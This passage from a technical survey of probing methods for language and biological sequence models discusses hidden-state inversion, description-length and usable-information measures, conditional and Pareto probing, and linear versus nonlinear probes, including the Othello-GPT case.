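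They then recovered the text itself with an algorithm, SIPIT, that uses the model's weights and the vectors of all tokens at one layer. Working from left to right, it tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. They leave efficient recovery from only the last token's vector to future work.

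They infer from these results that missing information is not why a probe fails. They are right that the information is present in the vectors their theorem covers, but its presence reveals little about how accessible it is. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly, at 27.5 seconds per token. SIPIT was much faster in their comparison, but both methods repeatedly run the model to test their guesses, which a linear probe does not do.

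### Averages and rounding

The theorem does not cover BERT, ESM-2 or DNABERT-2, which use context from both sides. A similar proof may well work for them, since smoothness doesn't depend on the direction of attention. The theorem also doesn't cover pooled vectors, because two sequences could have the same average even if all their token vectors differ.

In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) checked whether any of 2,000 human DNA sequences shared the same averaged vector, using DNABERT-2, Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer v2. At a length of 100 nucleotides, none of the roughly 2 million pairs did. They point out that a sample like this can't establish that different sequences always have different averaged vectors.

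They also trained networks to reconstruct the sequences from the averages. They measured the results by edit similarity, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated DNA sequences score roughly one half because DNA has only four letters. For Nucleotide Transformer, similarity fell from 0.98 at 10 nucleotides to 0.68 at 100. For Evo 2, it fell from nearly 1.00 at 15 nucleotides to 0.67 at 100. For DNABERT-2, it fell from 0.56 to 0.51, so the network recovered little even from short sequences. As with any failed probe, a low score could mean that averaging destroyed the information or that the network failed to extract it.

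The proof also assumes exact real numbers, but computers store vectors with limited precision. A vector of 768 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^12,288 possible values, and there are 4^n DNA sequences of length n. When n exceeds 6,144, there are more sequences than vectors, so some sequences must share a vector. Real genomes contain only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so these collisions may never occur in practice.

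Coarser rounding does cause collisions among real inputs. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the last-token vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a large sample of English texts and found no collisions at 16 or 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding step δ that avoids collisions depends on m, the smallest distance between any two vectors. Rounding moves each of the d coordinates by at most δ/2, so it moves the whole vector by at most √d · δ/2. Two vectors can collide only if at least one of them moves m/2 or more, so there can be no collisions when δ < m/√d.

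A probe needs the differences between vectors to be large enough to learn from limited data. If two vectors differ only in their last decimal places, a probe trained on a few thousand noisy examples is unlikely to make use of the difference.

### Gain over a control

Since the total information is known in advance, Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring how much a representation adds to something simpler. A control function c removes part of the information from the vector. Theirs works out which word the vector belongs to, then looks up a fixed vector for that word, so all information about the sentence disappears. The gain is

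gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

The true gain can't be negative, because c(R) is computed from R. To estimate it, a researcher trains one probe on R and another on c(R), then subtracts the first probe's loss from the second's. Hewitt and colleagues note that in practice this is the familiar comparison with a baseline. But the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound. The estimate is too low when the probe on R has the larger KL, and too high when the probe on c(R) does.

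The experiments used multilingual BERT and part-of-speech tags in eleven languages. The main control was fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. A second control gave the probe only the word's identity. The table shows each probe's loss in bits per word, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Language | BERT | fastText | Word identity | BERT's gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
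| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 | −0.00 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
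| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues take this to mean that the part of speech of most words is fairly unambiguous, which makes tagging a poor test of what a model does with context. They attribute the negative gains to the difficulty of learning from limited data. In Turkish, apart from sampling error, the KL divergence for the BERT probe must have been at least about 0.13 bits higher than for the fastText probe.

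The word-identity column shows how strongly the estimates depend on how easy a representation is to learn from. A word's fastText vector is computed from the word, so it can't hold more information about the tag than the word's identity does. Yet the fastText probe had a lower loss than the word-identity probe in all eleven languages, by 0.65 bits in Turkish. Word identity alone doesn't help a probe with words it never saw in training, but fastText does because it gives related words similar vectors.

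BERT did better on dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its head, such as subject or object. It beat fastText in every language, with the largest gain, 12%, in English. That figure is a share of the labels' total entropy, which makes the improvement look smaller than it is. English dependency labels have an entropy of 4.48 bits. FastText left 1.00 bits and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText.

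With perfect probes, the gain would equal I(T; S | W), the information that the sentence S adds about the label T beyond what the word W provides. This quantity is a property of the language and would be the same for every injective model, so even the gain would not describe BERT.

### The missing definition

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and Cotterell called the 2020 result unintuitive and traced the problem to its assumption of unlimited data and computation, under which nobody would need a pretrained model. They proposed a measure that depends on how much data the probe has seen. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), which builds on the 2020 work, also replaces mutual information with a measure that depends on the probe.

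In their 2020 paper, Pimentel and colleagues had acknowledged another reading of the experiments with simple probes, in which BERT makes information the sentence already contains easier to extract. They argued that the number of layers in a probe can't define this ease, because a network with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough. The amount of training data matters too, since some functions would take an unreasonably large dataset to learn. They offered no definition, but concluded that researchers should stop concentrating on the size of probes or the quantity of information and work out what ease of extraction means.

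## Can a score be weighed against the probe's complexity?

The argument for powerful probes left "ease of extraction" undefined, but other work from 2020 and 2021 proposed several definitions. Some count the bits or labeled examples needed to learn the task from the vectors. Others fix the family of probes beforehand or report accuracy at every level of probe complexity. These definitions can rank the same layers differently because each leaves different choices to the researcher.

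### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov treat probing as a communication problem. A sender who has the vectors and their labels tries to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the vectors.

If both sides had the same trained probe, the cost would be easy to work out. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p, so a label that the probe predicts with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one that it predicts with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014. All n labels together cost

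data cost = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

which is the probe's cross-entropy summed over the dataset. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, and sending it also takes bits. A probe that has memorized a big table makes the labels cheap to send but is itself expensive. The description length is the total of the two costs.

The online code avoids sending the probe's weights. It splits the labels into blocks and uses the chain rule of probability:

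p(all labels) = p(block 1) · p(block 2 | block 1) · p(block 3 | blocks 1 and 2) · …

Taking −log₂ turns this product into a sum with one cost per block. At the start neither side has a trained probe, so the sender uses a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the first block, with the same random seed, and arrive at identical weights. The sender uses that probe's probabilities to encode the second block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, then

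online code = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed over i from 1 to S − 1

In this scheme, a probe never predicts a label it trained on, so memorizing individual examples doesn't shorten the code. The code is short when a probe can learn the task from few labels.

The table works through an invented case with 1,000 residues, three classes of secondary structure and two sets of vectors, A and B.

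| Labels sent | Labels the probe trained on | Loss per label, A | Bits, A | Loss per label, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.585 | 158.5 | 1.585 | 158.5 |
| 101–400 | 100 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.5 | 450 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.8 | 480 | 1.1 | 660 |
| Total | | | 938.5 | | 1,268.5 |

Suppose a probe trained on all 1,000 labels has a loss of 0.7 bits per label on new residues with either set. A and B would score equally in an ordinary evaluation, but B's code is 330 bits longer. Encoding 1,000 labels with the finished probe would take only 700 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of the online code as the bits needed to describe the probe, here 238.5 for A and 568.5 for B. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area between the curve and its final level on a plot of loss against the number of labels.

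### Sending the probe itself

The variational code includes the weights explicitly. Both sides agree beforehand on a prior distribution α, which states how plausible each weight value is before any labels arrive. Sending every weight at a fixed high precision would be very wasteful for a neural network. The sender instead describes the weights by a distribution β, which can be wide wherever the exact value matters little:

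variational code = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, weights)

KL(β ‖ α) is the number of bits needed to describe the weights. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight that must be close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.01, takes about 6.6 bits. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is good enough, it takes 1.2 bits, and a weight that can keep its prior distribution takes none. Training minimizes the whole expression, so extra complexity remains only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weights. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favors removing whole hidden units, so the trained probe also shows how many units the task needed.

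### ELMo's layers in kilobits

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its random-tag control. They used an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and ended the blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the training words. Code lengths are in kilobits, and a uniform code would take roughly 5,100.

| Vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real | Online code, random | Variational code, real | Variational code, random |
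|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| ELMo, second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

On the first layer, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags are only 5.6 points apart, but the online code is more than five times as long for random tags. On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags still needed the longer code. Part of the extra length is unavoidable because nobody can predict a random tag the first time its word appears, so the sender has to transmit every word's tag. The pruned probes are consistent with this explanation, since those for the first layer kept 55 and 35 hidden units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

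Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov repeated the word-vector comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy gave the misleading result in eight of them, and description length in none. Changing the random seed could also reverse the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two layers (97.48 against 97.31 with one seed, 97.38 against 97.48 with another). Voita and Titov conclude that researchers no longer need to search for a good probe setting. That goes too far, because all ten settings were MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. A linear probe or an attention head might give quite different lengths.

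Code length also leaves open which ELMo layer better represents parts of speech. The code is shorter for the first layer (96 kilobits versus 115), but selectivity is higher for the second (7.9 points versus 5.6). Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the first layer's accuracy comes from easy word lookup. The codes for random tags support this, since learning the lookup table takes 515 kilobits from the first layer and 717 from the second. A shorter code for real tags may therefore come from easier lookup.

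For a random-weight baseline, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. On a larger set of part-of-speech data, the first layer scored 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, and the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long. With word vectors alone, the code was 462 kilobits. Voita and Titov describe the random network's gain from context as at most half the trained network's. This is true of the online code's compression ratios on this task, but the random network shortens the code by 62% as much as the trained one (168 kilobits compared with 270).

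### More labels can change the ranking

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) argue that collecting more labels may change which representation scores best. They plot a probe's loss against the number of training examples. Validation loss is the height of this curve at one dataset size, and description length is the area under it up to that size, so both depend on the size of the dataset.

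In their theoretical example, each input is a string of d bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. One representation is the label with some random errors, and the other is the raw string. With few examples, the noisy label gives better predictions because it is useful immediately. With somewhat more than d examples, a probe that solves linear equations can identify the hidden subset from the raw strings and predict every label correctly.

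The ranking of real layers can also change with the number of examples. Whitney and colleagues tested ELMo on part-of-speech tagging. With 461 examples, the word vectors had the shortest code, at 885 nats, compared with 1,009 for the first layer and 1,018 for the second (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 474,838 examples, the first layer had the shortest code, at 52,649 nats, compared with 65,469 for the second layer and 92,403 for the word vectors.

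Large datasets cause a related problem. If the labels aren't perfectly predictable, every additional example adds bits to the description length, but the bits due to learning grow more slowly. With enough data, the description length depends mostly on the final loss and barely reflects how hard the labels were to learn.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss ε instead of a dataset size. Surplus description length counts only the loss above the target, and ε sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach it:

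surplus = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), over i = 1, 2, 3, …

sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

Here L(n) is the expected loss of a probe trained on n examples. In the invented example with ε = 0.9 bits, A has a surplus of 68.5 + 30 = 98.5 bits and B has 68.5 + 180 + 120 = 368.5 bits. Among the sizes tried, A first reaches the target at 400 labels and B at 1,000. More data would not change these numbers if the loss keeps falling.

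With ε = 0.1 nats, ELMo's first layer needed 237,967 examples and its second layer 474,838. The factor of two probably reflects which sample sizes were tested, so the real difference may be smaller. The word vectors never reached the target. With only 461 examples, the result for all three was "more than 461", which avoids a ranking the data couldn't support.

Setting a target replaces one choice with another, though, because the result depends on the target ε. In the bit-string example, a loose ε favors the noisy label and a strict one favors the raw string. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the target. They also acknowledge that their measures still depend on the probe and how it learns.

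Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid choosing a target by subtracting the final probe's own test loss:

excess = online code − n · test loss

For A this gives 938.5 − 700 = 238.5 bits, the same as the model cost above. The measure was designed for fine-tuning, to distinguish bringing out an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. It is close to zero when labels are chosen at random for each example, because the model learns nothing from them that helps with new examples.

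Another common adjustment divides the uniform code length by the online code length. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses this compression score to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. The ratio puts the scores on one scale but doesn't remove the effect of dataset size. With the same vectors and probe, A's score is 634 / 458.5 = 1.38 after 400 labels and 1585 / 938.5 = 1.69 after 1,000.

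### Information that a stated probe can use

Xu and colleagues leave the cost of learning aside and restrict the probe. The researcher picks a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | x)

and usable information is the reduction from seeing the vector:

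I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the same minimum without any input. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that the family may approach without reaching.) Usable information is never negative because the family must include predictors that ignore their input, as a linear probe does when its weights are zero. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a suitable family of linear predictors for a numerical target, it equals the target's variance multiplied by R², the share of that variance explained.

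Processing can create usable information. Suppose a vector's two coordinates, a and b, are independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The best linear probe gives each class a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit and the usable information is zero. If the next layer adds a third coordinate c = ab, the label equals a + b − 2c. A linear probe can now separate the classes perfectly, so the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information between the vector and the label is 1 bit both before and after the layer.

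Mutual information can't increase this way because it allows every function. If t is the processing step, any prediction f(t(x)) is already a function of x, so computing t first makes no new predictions available. With a restricted family V, f may be in V while f(t(·)) is not, in which case the layer has computed something the probe could not. This expresses mathematically the difference between present and accessible information, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) restates it for labels that a representation encodes in a highly nonlinear way.

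Usable information is defined by the best member of the family, however many examples it takes to find it. If the lowest loss the family can reach on the invented vectors is 0.7 bits, A and B both hold 1.585 − 0.7 = 0.885 usable bits, even though a probe needs far more labels to learn from B. Hewitt and colleagues therefore see description length and usable information as complementary.

### Crediting a layer for what it adds

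Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from a layer's score, but this can hide a real contribution. Suppose that word identity removes 3.5 of 4 bits of uncertainty about a tag, and that a layer encodes only the 0.5 bits that depend on context. The difference is −3 bits, as if the layer were nearly worthless. Conditional probing gives the baseline B to both probes, which turns the result into +0.5 bits. In terms of usable information, it estimates

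I_V(layer → label | B) = H_V(label | B) − H_V(label | B, layer)

Hewitt and colleagues tested this with linear probes on five properties. Results changed less for the names of grammatical relations than for parts of speech. For those names, ELMo's first layer led its second by 0.18 bits with plain subtraction and by 0.13 bits with conditional probing. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning barely changed the trends across layers.

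The estimates contain errors. In theory, a conditional score can't be lower than the plain difference, because the probe can ignore B. But for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the conditional score is 0.17 and the plain difference is 0.18. Errors of around 0.01 bits are therefore possible, and the first layer's remaining lead on fine-grained part-of-speech tags is only about that size.

A layer can have a positive conditional score without adding new information. If the baseline is (a, b) and the layer's vector is ab, a linear probe gains a full bit, even though the layer was computed from the baseline alone. So some of the gain over word vectors could come from transforming those vectors rather than from context. A baseline with a separate coordinate for every word would rule this out, since a linear probe could then fit any rule that depends only on the word. DNA models need a different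 baseline, and *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* examines how much they add to sequence composition.

The gain can also shrink because there is less to gain. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires them to infer how much the true effects differ between studies. When the test data came from a different distribution, the conditional gain for a key quantity fell from an R² of 0.58 to 0.31. The most that any linear readout could have gained, which Garg calls the headroom, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the model recovered about 95% of it both times. The smaller gain therefore does not by itself show that the representation got worse. Dividing by the headroom requires a good estimate of what the full input can predict, and an estimate that is too low makes the model look better than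 it is.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* that neither accuracy nor simplicity makes sense as the only goal. Maximizing accuracy is just building the best tagger. With the simplest probes, a plain encoding of word identity beats BERT, because such probes can't use much else.

"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" trains many probes on each representation and plots their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarizes the plot in one number, but the paper advises against reporting it without the plot.

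They try several measures of complexity for the plot. For linear probes, they use the rank of the weight table or its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values and roughly measures the table's total size across its independent directions. For MLPs, they shuffle the labels and record accuracy on the training set, which shows how much the probe can memorize.

Each scale has weaknesses. The nuclear norm depends on the vectors' units, because multiplying all the vectors by ten lets a probe make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large. In these experiments, the word-identity vectors were also trained with the probe, while the other representations stayed fixed. If the norm covers only the weight table, as its formula suggests, it didn't count part of the lookup table, which may help explain why word identity looked so good at low complexity. The memorization scale fails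 on small datasets, such as the 968 mouse sequences. Even a linear probe can fit almost any labels on those, so simple and complex probes would score nearly the same on this scale.

On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, word identity and fastText beat BERT at every nuclear norm. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this to the task, since looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training labels already gives the correct tag 83 to 87% of the time in those languages. They then had probes predict every word's grammatical head, which recovers the whole sentence structure. The hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but was slightly behind in Marathi, at 0.25 against 0.27.

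### Letting the evidence choose the probe

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, let each representation have the probe that suits it. They score a pair of representation and probe by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over all the weights that the prior allows:

evidence = ∫ p(labels | vectors, weights) · p(weights) d(weights)

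A small example shows why this penalizes unnecessary flexibility. Ten sequences with two classes have 1,024 possible labelings. Suppose a rigid probe can produce only four of them, each with a prior probability of 1/4, and a flexible one can produce all 1,024 with equal probability. If the true labeling is among the four, the evidence is 1/4 for the rigid probe and 1/1,024 for the flexible one. If it isn't, the evidence is zero for the rigid probe and still 1/1,024 for the flexible one.

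The negative base-2 logarithms of the two probabilities are 2 and 10 bits, which are also description lengths. By the chain rule, −log₂ of the evidence equals the length of an online code that sends one label at a time and predicts each by averaging over all weights still plausible. The variational code gives an upper bound on this length, which exceeds it by the KL divergence between β and the exact distribution of the weights given the labels.

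Immer and colleagues compared linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers, at many strengths of weight decay, on 28 language tasks. For properties of words and word pairs, an MLP usually had the highest evidence. Linear probes could also overfit when weight decay was weak. On two sentence tasks, linear probes had the highest evidence for every representation, probably because the averaged vectors were of little use and the probes mostly predicted the most common class. FastText did better than BERT on tense and on all the word-level tasks in Turkish, a language whose many word endings suit FastText's use of word fragments.

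They report that random representations never beat pretrained ones and present this as solving a known problem with probing. But their random vectors were new noise for each occurrence of a word, so they held no information, unlike the vectors of an untrained network.

### What remains for the researcher to choose

| Measure | Probe | Other choices | Effect of dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online code | Architecture and training procedure | Where the blocks end | Can change the ranking |
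| Variational code | Architecture | Prior over weights | Can change the ranking |
| Surplus description length, ε sample complexity | Architecture and training procedure | Target loss | None once the probe reaches the target |
| Usable information | Family | None | Affects only the estimate |
| Conditional probing | Family | Baseline | Affects only the estimate |
| Pareto hypervolume | Range of probes to try | Complexity scale and its upper limit | Can change accuracy and memorization |
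| Bayesian evidence | Set of families to choose from | Prior over weights | Can change the ranking |

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object that a researcher can "hack" the prior to make any preferred probe look simple. This objection applies to both the variational code and the evidence. The online code has no explicit prior, but the architecture, initialization and optimizer act like one because they determine which rules a probe learns quickly. Hewitt and colleagues make the choice of probe family explicit and treat it as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. This approach seems clearest for a claim such as "a linear probe can read secondary structure from layer 20". For a claim about ease of learning, the full curve of loss against number of labels is more useful than any single score, since readers can calculate the online code, the surplus and the sample complexity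 from it.

### Few uses on biological models

These measures are still rare in work on biological models from 2025 and 2026. Garg comes closest, with a headroom score for scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. Garg tested whether scGPT's frozen vectors reflect how much a gene's activity varies between cells beyond what sequencing depth predicts, and found that they do so only partially.

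Studies more typically report plain scores. Joeres and colleagues used correlation coefficients to score linear and nearest-neighbor probes on thirteen protein models. In one of their checks, 15% of the data was enough to find a layer of ESM-2 that reached at least 95% of the best score. This suggests that the choice of layer can be fairly stable across dataset sizes, but the check covered only a sevenfold range, whereas ELMo's layers changed rank over a thousandfold range. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of frozen DNA models, scores logistic regression in one-shot, ten-shot and full-data settings, which gives three rough points on a learning curve. *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (2024) found that ProtTrans5's vectors contain information about which proteins interact, but it estimated mutual information, which doesn't show how easily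 a probe could use that information.

Computation is unlikely to be the obstacle. With Voita and Titov's block sizes, the ten probes for an online code train on 0.1% to 50% of the labels, which adds up to about one pass through the full training set, and the frozen model has to process each sequence only once. Protein data need more care in choosing the blocks. If related proteins fall into different blocks, a probe can learn a family's structure from one member and encode the others' labels using few bits, so the code would be short partly because the dataset is redundant.

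## What does it mean when a nonlinear probe beats a linear one?

Most methods for weighing a probe's score against its complexity let the researcher choose the family of probes, usually logistic regression or a small MLP. When the MLP scores higher, the model may store the property in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, or the MLP may have computed the property from simpler ones. The two-coordinate example from the discussion of usable information is the smallest case that fits both descriptions.

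In that example, a model stores two yes/no features, a and b, on separate axes, and the label is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. A linear probe gives each corner of the resulting square a score s = ua + vb + c. Whatever the weights, the scores at opposite corners have the same total:

s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1) = u + v + 2c

To classify all four corners correctly, a linear probe would need negative scores at (0,0) and (1,1) and positive scores at (0,1) and (1,0). This is impossible because a linear score has the same total over both pairs, and here one total would be negative and the other positive. A line can therefore get at most three corners right. For example, the rule a + b > 0.5 fails only at (1,1). When the corners are equally common, logistic regression doesn't find even a three-corner solution, because it minimizes log loss rather than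 the number of errors.

An MLP with two hidden units gets all four corners right. If g replaces negative numbers with zero, the expression

g(a + b) − 2g(a + b − 1)

equals 0 at (0,0), 1 at (1,0) and (0,1), and 2 − 2 = 0 at (1,1). The model could also do this work itself by adding the product ab as a third coordinate, after which a linear probe is enough.

### Does the square encode the label?

On the view that Pimentel and colleagues defended in 2020, the two-coordinate vectors already encode the label, because a and b determine it completely and their product adds no information. A defender could also point out that the model's next layer is nonlinear too and could compute the XOR in one step, as the probe does.

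The opposing view is that the model has computed a and b, and the probe has computed the XOR. The same MLP would succeed with any other pair of features. A model with 100 linearly readable yes/no features has 4,950 such pairs, and few of their XORs would be properties anyone thinks the model has learned. A later layer could compute one of them, but that doesn't mean any layer does. This view is more useful to a researcher who wants to know what the model has computed, because it separates the two versions of the square.

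Even a successful linear probe doesn't show that the model computed the label for a purpose. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, found that linear probes could read XORs of unrelated features from the text model LLaMA-2-13B. One was the XOR of whether a statement was true and whether it contained the word "banana", which seems useless for predicting text. A commenter suggested that the model may compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because the same attention heads carry both. Any such systematic difference leaves a small trace that depends on both features, and a linear probe can find it in a vector with thousands of coordinates.

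These traces could also mislead a linear probe trained on an ordinary feature. If all the training statements are about geography, "true" and "true XOR about geography" are perfectly correlated, and a probe that relied on the XOR would give reversed answers on other topics. Marks and the commenters mostly expect the XOR directions to be too weak for this to happen often.

### Why researchers prefer linear readouts

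The main argument for linear probes is that the frozen model can itself easily use linear features. In a transformer, attention heads and hidden units begin by taking weighted sums of a vector's coordinates. A feature that lies along one direction is directly available to all of them, whereas each would need an extra nonlinear step to use the XOR of two features. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, calls linear features a natural choice for a network that consists mostly of matrix multiplications. But later layers don't necessarily use the features that are easily available to them. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, found time-series models whose forecasts don't properly follow parameters that linear probes recover.

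The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this argument. In its common form, it says that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of their vectors. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes it as

f(x) = A z(x)

where f(x) is the vector for input x, z(x) lists the strengths of M features, and each column of A is one feature's direction. For any input, at most K of the strengths are above zero. M can be far larger than the number of coordinates, in which case the directions can't all be perpendicular.

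*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates two parts of the linear representation hypothesis. One is that features add up to form the vector, and the other is that a weighted sum can recover each feature. The first can be true without the second, because when directions overlap, a weighted sum for one feature also picks up parts of others. A nonlinear decoder can remove some of this interference by using the fact that few features are active at once, and the paper proves a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoding can achieve. An MLP may therefore beat a linear probe even if the model stores every feature as a direction.

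*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Many assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods. The strong version, that all features are directions, has counterexamples. The weak version, that some are, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should name the model, the layer, the feature, the evaluation data and the error it tolerates. Instead of claiming that "DNABERT-2 represents splice sites linearly", a researcher would claim that a linear probe identifies donor sites in a particular dataset from layer 12 of DNABERT-2 with at most 10% error.

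They also point out that the mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer, whose vectors go straight into a weighted sum and a softmax, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in middle layers. Nobody has fully explained why.

### Features that are not single directions

Some of the counterexamples are curves. According to the survey, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle. A linear probe can still separate any run of neighboring days from the rest, so it would work for "Wednesday" or "weekend" but not for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". Of the 128 ways to divide seven days into two labeled classes, a line can produce 44, which matches Cover's formula. Whether a linear probe fails may therefore depend on how the researcher groups the days.

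Circles may also be weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that they can arise when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional and linear. The paper treats features that store a value, such as a coordinate, as a more serious exception, because doubling the feature doesn't double its representation, as a strict definition of linearity requires.

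Other information is hard to read out linearly but forms no known shape. Lee and colleagues describe work in which a linear map could turn text models' vectors for countries into their vectors for the capitals, but no linear map did the same for companies and their CEOs, although the models had learned both kinds of fact well. The linear relations appeared mainly between names that often occurred together in the training text.

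Joeres and colleagues allowed for such cases in protein models by adding a nearest-neighbor probe, which predicts from the ten closest training vectors. It would solve the XOR square if the vectors formed tight clusters at the corners, and it could read any grouping of days from the circle. Because the probe works on so many shapes, its success doesn't show which one the model uses.

### The Othello board

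The best-known dispute over a nonlinear probe concerns a model trained on Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only the list of squares played and trained it to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

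Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on an untrained network. An MLP probe was wrong on only 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Linear probes reached 79.6% on this model and 76.4% on a second one that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. About 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every occupied square but guessed its color at random would score 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%. Both linear scores are close to that figure, so the probes apparently separated occupied squares from empty ones but recovered little information about color.

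Nanda found the reason while inspecting individual neurons, some of which were active on every other move. The model predicts moves for both players, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be 1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for the opponent's. If black is 1 and white is −1, then

color = t · m

which is an XOR written with 1 and −1. A direction that means "black" on one move means "white" on the next, so a linear probe trained on all moves finds almost nothing. When Nanda trained one on only the odd or only the even moves, it was nearly perfect, and it transferred reasonably well to the other moves once its output was flipped.

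Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared probes trained on two sets of labels. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy and MLPs 98.7%. With the relative labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes succeed with relative labels, even on a model with a single layer.

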